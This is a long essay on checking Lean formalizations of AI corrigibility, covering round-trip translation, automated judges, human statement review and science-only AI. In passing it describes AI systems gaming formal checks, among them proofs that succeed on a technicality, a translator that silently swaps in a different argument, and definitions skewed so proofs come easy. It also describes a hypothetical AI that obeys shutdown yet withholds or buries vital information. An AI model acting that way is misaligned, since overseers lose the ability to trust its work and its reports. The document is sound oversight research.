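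A round trip can miss an error in a formal definition when the restatement copies the definition's names. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran a round trip on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and left the names of the formal predicates visible. The restatements tended to repeat those names word for word. If a definition that mentions `Subagent` comes back as a sentence about subagents, its author learns nothing about which systems count as subagents.

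An AI translator can describe a specification correctly despite a misleading name. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification called `remove_front` that removes the last element of a list. The AI translator reported this correctly, but it could see the whole specification, which was only three lines long. A translator that sees a name without its definition can rely only on the name, which is why definitions are unfolded before anything is hidden.

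Unfolding has to stop somewhere, though. The final theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, too many to restate readably. Mathlib's definitions are a natural place to stop, but the restatement then leaves out their conventions. The flawed definition of a beneficial policy, `0 ≤ ∫ ω, u ω ∂P`, would be restated as "the expected utility is at least 0", which is exactly what its author meant. The reader wouldn't learn that Mathlib sets the integral to 0 when the function isn't integrable, which is why the policy that loses in every outcome satisfies the definition. A list of such defaults alongside the definition would help.

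Using the same AI model in both directions can also hide errors. If the model drops a condition when it first formalizes a rule, and drops it again on the way back, the two formal versions agree and both are wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results suggest that agreement is only moderate evidence of faithfulness. Before repairs, the two versions were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, a separate language model judged that 16% of the restatements that had passed were unrelated to the original rule or contradicted it, compared with 29% of those that had failed.

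### Proving two versions equivalent

An equivalence proof can be worthless for theorems, even though it looks like the most rigorous part of the procedure. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because we can prove each from the axioms without using the other. If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, we could also prove in Lean that it is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, run into this difficulty. They count a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept. One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as a closed interval, has a maximum, so that some point $x$ satisfies $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. An unfaithful version requires only that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$, which is trivial because $x$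 can be $y$. Both are theorems, so each can be proved without using the other. That makes them provably equivalent, and the trivial version counts as faithful under the definition. Their program allows Lean only 30 seconds per proof, which makes this shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, guard against it by checking that each proof uses the statement it is supposed to start from.

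Mohammad and Sheikh also describe "convention drift", a change of convention that they say no test based on provability can detect. Their example is the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, formalized for monoids, a wider class of structures in which elements need not have inverses. The statement is false for monoids. For example, the map that adds the two entries of a pair of non-negative whole numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. The change therefore does affect what is provable, and their tests missed it.

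The problem of trivial equivalence doesn't arise for definitions, since two definitions of corrigibility are equivalent only if exactly the same agents satisfy both. For example, one could prove in Lean that obedience implies obedience on distribution, and use a counterexample to show that the converse is false.

Equivalence proofs are most useful when a trusted version already exists. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks each trusted theorem into simpler consequences called shadows. If the theorem is "A implies both B and C", its shadows are "A implies B" and "A implies C". A new translation passes if it implies every shadow and follows from all of them together. A translation that omits C fails the first test, and one that adds an unwanted conclusion fails the second. The results matched expert judgments in 98.8% of cases. On 178 postgraduate or research-level problems,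 the best AI system produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% and a faithful translation for only 11.2%.

*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) likewise scores translations by having a language model try to prove that each translation and a reference imply each other. But nobody has a trusted definition of corrigibility to serve as the reference. The field also lacks a set of properties that fully characterizes corrigibility, as the universal property characterizes Ext. An author could still prove a new definition equivalent to an existing one, but the new definition would then have all the same faults.

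### How well automated judges do

Without a reference, someone has to compare the restatement with the intention, and developers increasingly use language models for this. The simplest method shows a model both the requirement and the formal text, without a round trip. Amster and colleagues suspected that a model that has just read the requirement is biased toward finding it in the formal text, so they compared this direct method with a round trip.

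The test set contained 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four formal languages. Many of the unfaithful texts were deliberately damaged versions of faithful ones. To stop a judge from succeeding merely by noticing edits, the set also included faithful texts that had been rewritten without changing the meaning. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faithful texts it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. When both methods were given the same advice about harmless rewrites and common errors, the direct judge scored between 83% and 89%, depending on the language, and the round trip scored 4 to 6 points higher. When the translator could see the requirement, the share of unfaithful texts that the judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, which supports hiding the requirement from the translator.

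However, most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, the direct judge caught 95.9% of the unfaithful texts and the round trip caught 88.4%. When checking a definition of corrigibility, missed errors matter more than false alarms, so on these figures the direct judge would be the better choice. The round trip's advantage also nearly vanished with the strongest judge tested, in a version that also showed the judge the formal text. In Mohammad and Sheikh's comparison, the direct judge did slightly better than back-translation. The round trip therefore seems worth running alongside a direct comparison, but not instead of one.

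Judges do much worse on long statements. Han and colleagues had three leading models vote on translations that compiled, with three votes each. On their hard problems, the majority vote accepted only 9% of the translations that experts considered correct, and fewer than a quarter of the translations it accepted were correct. On short undergraduate statements, both figures were close to 90%.

Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if two models from different companies each scored it at least 9 out of 10. Their AI agent translated 227 university-level statements; 87.2% of the translations compiled and 57.7% met this standard. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. But when GPT-5.2, one of the judges, graded two newer models, other recent models reviewed its 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. One of these reviewers had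 access to Lean. An older judge can therefore be reasonably accurate about translators of its own generation but mostly wrong when it rejects translations by better ones.

False alarms do harm if an AI revises whatever the judge rejects. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, prove bounds on the damage for a fixed sequence of drafts. Suppose a system returns a correct formalization for 80% of problems and a wrong one for 10%. Add a judge that misses 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The share of problems with a wrong result could fall to 3%, but it could also rise to

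$$10\% + 80\% \times 5\% = 14\%,$$

because a correct draft that the judge rejects may give way to a wrong one that passes.

### Finding every defect

To repair a definition, an author needs to know what is wrong with it, as well as whether it is faithful overall. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could identify specific errors, using FaithAlign, a set of 460 pairs of informal and Lean texts. Experts had matched the corresponding phrases in each pair and marked every mismatch, and the models had to do the same.

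The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the right overall verdict about 93% of the time, with faithful and unfaithful pairs weighted equally. Its F1 score for locating defects was only 47.8%. This score combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model finds, and gives partial credit for marking roughly the right phrase. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more. Letting one broad answer count for several defects raised the last figure only to 9.8%. Repeating the test did not help much, since on average across the eight models, 64% of defects were missed in all three runs.

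The gap between 93% and 4.5% arises because one defect is enough to show that a translation is unfaithful. Shutdown instructability has several defects, including manipulation and the undefined word "subagent". A judge that reports one of them is right to reject the definition as a match for corrigibility, but fixing only that one would leave the definition inadequate.

Astra did even worse on defects that involved the surrounding definitions or source text, failing to match 69% of them even though it was given this context. Mathlib's default for integrals is a convention that forms part of such context.

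### When the text does not settle the answer

Feng and colleagues withheld the informal context for 85 further items, so that whether the Lean version was faithful depended on an unstated convention. The correct answer was "undecidable", which Astra gave 28.2% of the time.

One item is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version covers any triangle with two given sides equal, including equilateral triangles. Some people count these as isosceles, and Euclid did not. Astra judged the item three times under each condition:

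| Convention the model received | Correct answer | Astra's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangles are isosceles | Faithful | Faithful all three times |
| Equilateral triangles are not isosceles | Unfaithful | Unfaithful all three times |
| None | Undecidable | Faithful all three times |

The model could apply either convention correctly, but when neither was specified, it adopted the first without mentioning that it had made a choice. This was typical. For 52 of the 85 items, Astra judged both readings correctly in every run but still gave a definite verdict every time the reading was not specified.

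These items are the closest analogue to corrigibility in any of the tests. "The AI shuts down when asked" doesn't specify what should happen if the AI prevents people from asking, and "All subagents shut down" doesn't specify whether a frozen trading program is a subagent. A judge that calls a formal definition faithful to either sentence has chosen one interpretation, and the author may never learn which. Corrigibility is also harder than the geometry. We can look up what Euclid meant by "isosceles", but researchers disagree about what they mean by "corrigible", so there is often no settled meaning to check a definition against.

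The experiment's design suggests a remedy. An author could submit the same definition twice, once with a note that a subagent is any program the AI has started, and once with a note that it is only a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. If the verdict changes, then any verdict given without a note depends on a choice of reading that a person ought to make. This relies on something current models do well, since Astra judged correctly at least 97% of the time when the reading was stated. But someone has to think of both readings first, as the researchers did for all 85 items.

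## Independent review of definitions and statements

In statement review, a person who did not write the definitions and theorem statements inspects them, while the machine checks the proofs. The main reason for this is that an author who has one reading of "subagent" in mind is less likely than someone else to think of another.

### What the reviewer reads

In September 2025 an AI agent called Gauss had just produced a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, asked how anyone should verify proofs of that size, and arrived at this procedure:

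1. Trace every definition that the main theorem depends on.
2. Copy the theorem and those definitions into a template, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
3. Have a person inspect the template.
4. Run lean4checker, which replays the whole project's proofs through Lean's kernel.
5. Run SafeVerify, which compares the template with the finished project. It confirms that the theorem still has the same meaning and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

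Only the inspection takes human judgment. For Gauss's theorem it was a small job, because the statement used a single definition from outside Mathlib.

Here is a template that applies the earlier definition of obedience to a toy machine, which shuts down when its battery is low or when someone asks:

```lean
def Obedient {World : Type} (stops : World → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ w, stops w true = true

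def design (batteryLow asked : Bool) : Bool := batteryLow || asked

theorem design_obedient : Obedient design := sorry
```

The reviewer has to read the definitions of both obedience and the machine. Suppose the finished project had `true` where the template has `batteryLow || asked`. The theorem would look the same and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would now be about a machine that is always off. SafeVerify is designed to catch such a substitution. Only a person could notice if the template itself contained the mistake, or if the real machine sometimes ignored requests in a way the model doesn't include.

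In 2025, SafeVerify handled one file at a time and trusted whatever that file imported, so Rute suggested running lean4checker as well. Comparator does a similar job and also runs the untrusted code in isolation. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. That seems right even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone, since a system that searches for anything Lean will accept may come across a loophole.

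Rute also asked whether a reviewer can blindly trust Mathlib's definitions, and suggested tracing definitions back to ones that many theorems already use. This is sensible, but a widely used definition can still include a convention that a reviewer wouldn't expect. For example, Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0.

### Ways a Lean certificate can mislead

In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a Lean proof written by AI, without supervision from a Lean expert, can be unsatisfactory or even worthless as a certificate. Tao listed these ways for it to go wrong:

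- The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three, or relies on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that changes how Lean processes the file.
- The formal statement contains a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality. The risk is greater if an AI wrote the statement too.

Software can handle most of the first item, but the second needs a reader, and readers miss errors. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the formal version of problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's questions was weaker than he intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof. In problem 480, someone had written $m \neq 0$ instead of $n \neq 0$.

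A surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. If an AI proved within minutes that some powerful system was corrigible, the first thing to check would be the definition. A hard proof doesn't show that the definition is right, because a wrong definition can be just as difficult to satisfy.

### How much there is to read

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can oversee AI-written arguments far too long for anyone to follow, provided they check the question and let Lean check the answer. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages. The statement takes two lines:

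```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

Anyone who knows whole numbers and powers can check the translation after an hour's introduction to Lean. Miranda concludes that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, but grants that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

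Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favorable example. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) describe the layers that most statements depend on. In Euclidean geometry, the bottom layer has primitive notions such as points, with axioms about them. Angles and triangles come next, then notation, lemmas and tactics, and finally theorems. Formalizing a statement looks easy when Mathlib already has the lower layers, but in a new field, building them is most of the work. Min and colleagues mention the Kepler conjecture, a single statement that took 11 years to formalize.

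The Kepler conjecture is a weak objection to Miranda. It concerns how densely equal balls can fill space, and a reviewer of its statement needs only the few definitions it uses, not the supporting lemmas. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a better example, because the team had to formalize substantial parts of a new theory before they could state their theorem.

Corrigibility looks more like the second case. A definition that covered all four clauses would have to define manipulation, safety measures and successor agents, none of which has a standard definition. For its AI formalization leaderboard, the Lean project asks for problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. Shutdown instructability might need no more setup than that, but only because it leaves the definitions of "subagent" and "shut down" to whoever builds the model.

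Mistakes in the lowest-level definitions also do the most damage. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* describes AI agents that inherited a wrong definition and worked around it instead of correcting it, until people had to undo everything that depended on it. In one case an agent kept failing to prove a theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. At that point a human expert can trace the dependencies and find the missing condition. It takes less work to review the lowest-level definitions first, before anyone builds on them.

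### What audits have found

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had AI agents formalize a textbook on differential equations whose subject is almost entirely absent from Mathlib. They then had a language model compare each formal statement with the textbook, and did the same for two other AI formalization projects:

| Project | Subject | Statements compared | Share that diverged from the source |
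|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath (their own) | Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | Analysis | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% |

OpenMath had no missing proofs and no extra axioms, so by the usual measures it was flawless.

Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the OpenMath verdicts by hand. They agreed with all 10 acceptances but only 8 of the 10 rejections, which suggests that the true rate is closer to a third, though the sample is very small. The figure for M2F is less informative because almost all its statements were compared with M2F's own descriptions of them, not with the original books. Meek and colleagues think the gap between OpenMath and RepoProver plausibly reflects how much of each subject Mathlib already covers. If so, a theory of corrigibility would be at the worse end of the range, because Mathlib covers little of that subject.

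The mistakes were mostly omissions and restrictions. One textbook definition introduced three quantities, but the Lean version defined only one. Several theorems had assumptions that the textbook doesn't make. A theorem about $n \times n$ matrices for every $n$ became seven theorems, for $n = 1$ to $7$. Each of these mistakes would be easy to repeat when formalizing corrigibility, for instance by including the clause about shutdown but forgetting the one about repairs.

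People make such mistakes as well. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a benchmark for testing AI systems. The audit, which combined Lean, a language model and human review, found that 104 statements were false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false, 56% in all. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, and the paper attributes most of the variation to how carefully people had curated the benchmarks.

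Min and colleagues cite an earlier review of ProofNet that had already found and corrected 118 human mistakes. If both audits applied the same standard, the earlier one caught at most 118 of 204 errors, or 58%. The standards may well have differed, since faithfulness is partly a matter of opinion, but one careful review evidently isn't enough to find all the errors.

Errors in definitions are harder to detect than false statements. People eventually notice that a statement is false, because nobody can prove it and somebody may disprove it. A definition cannot be false, but it can fail to match the informal meaning, and attempts at proof may not reveal the mismatch.

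### Designs that rely less on one reader

A project can have two teams formalize the same notion separately and then try to prove that the results agree:

```lean
theorem teams_agree (a : Agent) : Corrigible₁ a ↔ Corrigible₂ a := sorry
```

If the definitions differ, trying to prove them equivalent should eventually produce an agent that satisfies one and not the other, and the teams can argue about that agent instead of the wording. The proof will usually take some work. One automatic checker that Min and colleagues describe is right 98% of the time when it declares two formal statements equivalent, but it recognizes only 48% of equivalent pairs. Comparing theorems requires such caution to avoid trivial equivalences, but two teams comparing definitions can use any proof that Lean accepts.

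The teams must share a definition of `Agent` or agree on a translation between their versions, and a mistake in either would affect both teams. They may also misread the same English in the same way, for instance by both taking "the AI shuts down when asked" to mean obedience on the training distribution. Different starting points would help. For example, one team could start from the four clauses and the other from a set of agreed cases.

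Collecting known cases from people who haven't seen the definition is also a form of independent review, and it complements reading the code. A reader of the formal text might pass over the word "subagent", but someone listing ways for an AI to evade shutdown without having seen the text might well think of leaving a trading program running. That person will miss technical errors that only a reader of the Lean code could find.

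Review can also be open to everyone. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, invites anyone to report or fix faulty statements. Open review works best when many people know what a statement should mean.

### The arithmetic of review

Some made-up numbers show what extra reviewers are worth. Suppose a theory of corrigibility rests on 30 definitions and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are right is

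$$0.97^{30} \approx 40\%.$$

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors, all of which the author then fixes correctly, lowers the chance of a mistake in each definition to 0.6%:

| Review | Chance that a given definition is still wrong | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 40% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% of errors | 0.6% | 83% |
| A second reviewer who catches 80% of what the first missed | 0.12% | 96% |
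| A second reviewer who catches only half of what the first missed | 0.3% | 91% |

The last row is more realistic for two people with the same training, since an error that one overlooked is likely to be hard for the other to see. A drop from 96% to 91% more than doubles the chance that something is still wrong, from 4% to 9%.

These inputs are probably too optimistic. The earlier ProofNet review could have caught at most 58% of errors under a common standard. At that rate, one reviewer would raise the 40% chance only to 68%. If a third of the definitions started out wrong, roughly as in OpenMath, two independent reviewers who each caught 80% of errors would leave a 67% chance that all 30 were right. Writing fewer definitions helps about as much as hiring reviewers. At the original error rate, 10 definitions have a 74% chance of all being right with no review.

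The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. If the same AI writes the definitions and the proofs, and its developers reward it for finished proofs, it has a reason to prefer definitions that make the theorem easy to prove. The resulting errors would be more common than accidental ones and perhaps harder to notice. Even a careful reviewer who shares the author's mistaken idea of corrigibility will catch fewer than 80% of the errors that follow from it.

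### Who checked the definitions in 2026

AI systems proved a series of major theorems in Lean during 2026, which provides some examples of keeping statements separate from proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the best example, because different people had written Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Other releases have also separated statements from proofs. OpenAI published ten results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture among them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found that the challenge statements were in a separate folder, so anyone could recheck the proofs with Comparator. It added that a person still has to read the translation from conjecture to Lean.

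That person has to read the Lean file as well as the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model an incorrect proof to translate into Lean. The proof was of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, but it wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without noting the change, and returned a different, valid proof.

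They found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. To bound $m$ derivatives of a certain function, the paper uses $m + 4$ derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorems use $m + 5$. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code captures a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem holds, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper. A mismatch between definitions could be worse, because an expert who approved a paper's account of "corrigible" would not have reviewed the definition in the Lean file.

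Bastounis and Hansen's team also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a program that could translate every text faithfully, but people can still settle what a particular definition means.

After mathematicians criticized how OpenAI had handled the Navier–Stokes result, the company set up an independent advisory group to help review and publicize new results, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). On December 4, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation but not under smooth deformation. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)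 cites a separate build report in which Lean accepted the central theorem, and 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) adds that the proof passed the check on axioms. The Lean proof covers the existence of a counterexample but not the papers' further results, such as that there are infinitely many. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* explains that the Lean proof also takes a different route from the papers.

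Those checks concern the proof, but the definitions also matter, since an overly strict definition of "smooth" could make an ordinary sphere count as a counterexample. Neither IT之家 nor 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) names anyone who had reviewed the definitions. 72news.ru quotes the topologist Paul Wedrich as saying that he and his colleagues had only begun to study the details.

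Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on November 30, had outside reviewers from the start. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes a panel of 21 researchers who assessed what the attack means for encryption in use. Several of them had seen the findings in advance. The article doesn't mention anyone checking the Lean definitions, and GIGAZINE's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026) notes that AI had helped write the Lean code.

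The lack of a named reviewer is less worrying in these fields than it would be for corrigibility, because their definitions were already settled. The Lean project's site lists the smooth Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions and John Milnor's exotic sphere in seven, and the four-dimensional result needs the same terms with only the dimension changed. The lattice papers concern Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, and cryptographers had defined and studied both problems for years. Any specialist can compare the Lean text with a textbook to check whether it is right. A specialist could also compare a Lean version of shutdown instructability line by line with Carey and Everitt's paper and find no fault, but the AI that obeys every request while withholding what its user needs to know would still satisfy the definition.

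## Who can judge definitions written by a science-only AI

If an AI invents its own definition of corrigibility, reviewers have no published paper to compare it with. A science-only AI would make the problem worse, because it is trained on science, engineering and mathematics, without the data it could use to model humans or itself.

### Why anyone would want such an AI

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges safety researchers to work more on AI that doesn't model people. Most approaches to safety instead have the AI learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of.

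Their main reason is that people need to audit an AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs transit systems, and engineers try it out on imaginary cities. Half its designs are good, and a good design impresses the engineers 90% of the time. If the AI knows only about transit, a bad design might impress them 10% of the time. A design that impresses them is then good with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\%.$$

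If the AI also has a model of what engineers like, a bad design might impress them 80% of the time, and the probability that a design that impresses them is good falls to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same audit is less informative when the AI can predict what the auditors like.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets a sign wrong in an AI that solves puzzles, it fails to solve them. The same mistake in an AI that has learned human preferences could make it pursue whatever people like least. OpenAI once had a small accident of this kind with its language model GPT-2, when a code change reversed the reward. The company had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

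Their last main worry is that an AI that models people well is already close to one that manipulates them. Garrabrant later explained, in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that he meant the two would look similar to someone inspecting the AI's internals. An inspector might one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but Garrabrant had no hope of telling manipulative thoughts about people from legitimate ones. A ban on human models would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

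Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a version of the idea called STEM AI. Its developers would train it on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools to check that it thinks about nothing else. Hubinger pointed out that STEM AI can't do alignment research, because its safety comes from never thinking about people. Asking it to define corrigibility therefore departs from the plan. It makes more sense to ask it to define agency, and the parts of corrigibility that look like mathematics or engineering.

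The Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) has a different restriction. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its actions are limited to estimating probabilities, and it is meant to have no goals. It may know a great deal about people, since its job includes explaining why they do things and when they lie. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) adds that the AI's training data should record most human text as something a person claimed, so that it learns to explain the claim instead of imitating the person. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, a property the paper calls consequence invariance.

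There seems to be no general-purpose AI of either kind yet. Narrow scientific systems exist, but AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and could not write a definition of corrigibility. The systems that proved the major theorems of 2026 don't qualify either, because models like Claude learned from vast amounts of human writing. Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that an AI that had never encountered human psychology would require a substantial departure from the usual training on internet text. Scientist AI was still under development in July 2026. The 2026 paper lists requirements for labeling the training data but has no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit behind the design, describes experiments to test the design's assumptions in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but only as proposals.

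### An argument that nobody can judge

Suppose that somebody builds a science-only AI anyway, asks it to define corrigibility, and receives a very long Lean file. The following argument concludes that nobody could tell whether the definition is adequate:

1. Corrigibility involves human matters, such as manipulation and informed consent.
2. Judging whether a definition is adequate requires a grasp of the notion it defines.
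3. A science-only AI has no grasp of human matters.
4. People do, but they cannot easily audit the AI's definitions.
5. So neither the AI nor people can judge whether the definition is adequate.

The conclusion is too strong as it stands, since a difficult audit may still be possible. The premises also need qualifying.

Much of corrigibility has little to do with human psychology. Shutting down on request, repairing a broken switch and building successors that people can stop are mostly engineering problems. Carey and Everitt define obedience in terms of a request and a shutdown, without referring to the mind of the person who makes the request. Agency depends even less on human psychology, and researchers test definitions of it on mice, thermostats and rocks.

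Informed consent is harder to separate from psychology. The silent AI obeys every request but withholds what the human needs to know. We could try to exclude it with a purely mathematical rule that requires an AI to share any information that would improve the human's decision. This works for an ideal reasoner, who can ignore whatever is irrelevant. But a real person who receives 10,000 true facts is likely to miss the one that matters, so the AI could bury the bad news in a long report and still obey the rule. A better rule would have to account for how much people can read and understand.

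The second premise is true of the judgment as a whole, but no single judge needs to do all of it. A mathematician can check the examples from the Liquid Tensor Experiment without knowing how Lean constructs Ext. Similarly, the AI could prove what its definition implies, and people could decide whether a corrigible system should behave that way. Researchers could also train small agents to satisfy the definition and watch what they do, as Hudson did with corrigible goals in gridworlds. Such experiments would miss problems that appear only in very capable systems, where trial and error may be too dangerous.

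People could try to make the third premise false by teaching the AI with known cases. They would describe various agents, say which are corrigible, and ask the AI for a rule that fits. But many rules fit any list. If every manipulative agent on the list sends more messages than the honest ones do, "sends many messages" fits as well as "manipulates people". A person would dismiss the first rule, but an AI that knows nothing about people has no reason to prefer the second. More varied cases would help, but if the AI eventually learned to recognize manipulation in new situations, it would know which messages manipulate people. That knowledge is a model of humans, which the restriction was supposed to prevent. So for manipulation, the third premise seems to hold as long as the restriction is in place.

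The fourth premise is true of reading the definition. Miranda's case for checking statements instead of proofs doesn't help much, because here the statement is the long part. But people can learn something about a definition without reading it, by asking for verdicts on agents that they have described themselves:

```lean
theorem honest_passes : Corrigible honestAI := sorry

theorem silent_fails : ¬ Corrigible silentAI := sorry
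```

People write the two statements and the descriptions of `honestAI` and `silentAI`. The AI supplies the definition of `Corrigible` and replaces each `sorry` with a proof, which Lean's kernel checks. If the AI can prove both statements, the definition classifies these two agents correctly, even if nobody understands how. It may still misclassify agents that nobody described.

Despite this argument, people can still judge the definition, because the AI can establish what it implies and people can decide whether those implications are right. But they will see only some of the implications, and they are least likely to think of the relevant cases involving manipulation.

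### Is a definition easier to check than to write?

This division of labor works only if people judge the implications well. Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate some research by whether a number has gone up, and ordinary science and mathematics by experiments and proofs. They can evaluate what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include attempts to formalize agency, among them the work of Kenton and colleagues. On this classification, proving a theorem about corrigible agents is mathematics, but judging whether its definition of "corrigible" is adequate is conceptual research.

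Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements about it last so long. He is still cautiously optimistic, because AI could first run many experiments on how to evaluate this kind of work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who can't spot them on their own. They could run the same experiment with flawed definitions of corrigibility.

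A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful. The commenter argued that research that makes AI more capable can ultimately be measured by objective results such as revenue, but people can evaluate alignment only by their own judgment, which may be faulty. Alignment research might therefore be inherently harder to automate.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect mistakes even from AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

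Bowkis and colleagues also warn that evidence can look independent when it isn't. If ten papers conclude that a new AI is safe because they share an assumption, they are much weaker evidence together than ten independent papers would be. Similarly, if ten sanity lemmas about corrigibility use the same mistaken definition of "deceives", they may all fail to reveal the same problem.

A single counterexample can refute a definition, which is an advantage over most conceptual work. Anyone can understand the example of the silent AI in a minute, but finding such a case may take far longer, as it did with Harms's measure of corrigibility. Checking a definition is therefore much easier than writing one when the definition is wrong and somebody has already found a counterexample.

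### Four candidate judges

The obvious judges are human specialists who understand both Lean and corrigibility. They could notice that a definition leaves "subagent" undefined, or that it repeats a mistake from an earlier paper. But they might struggle to judge a definition that uses unfamiliar concepts or is far more sophisticated than their own. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AIs debate it. He suggests that string theorists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory.

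A larger group of people could pool known cases without reading any Lean. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then reconsider. This would reveal disagreements about the notion, such as whether an AI that presses its own shutdown button is corrigible. But the members may all overlook the same form of manipulation. Someone also has to translate each case into the AI's formal model, which can omit the detail that matters. For example, if the model has no variable for what the AI tells its users, then the silent AI and an honest one have the same description.

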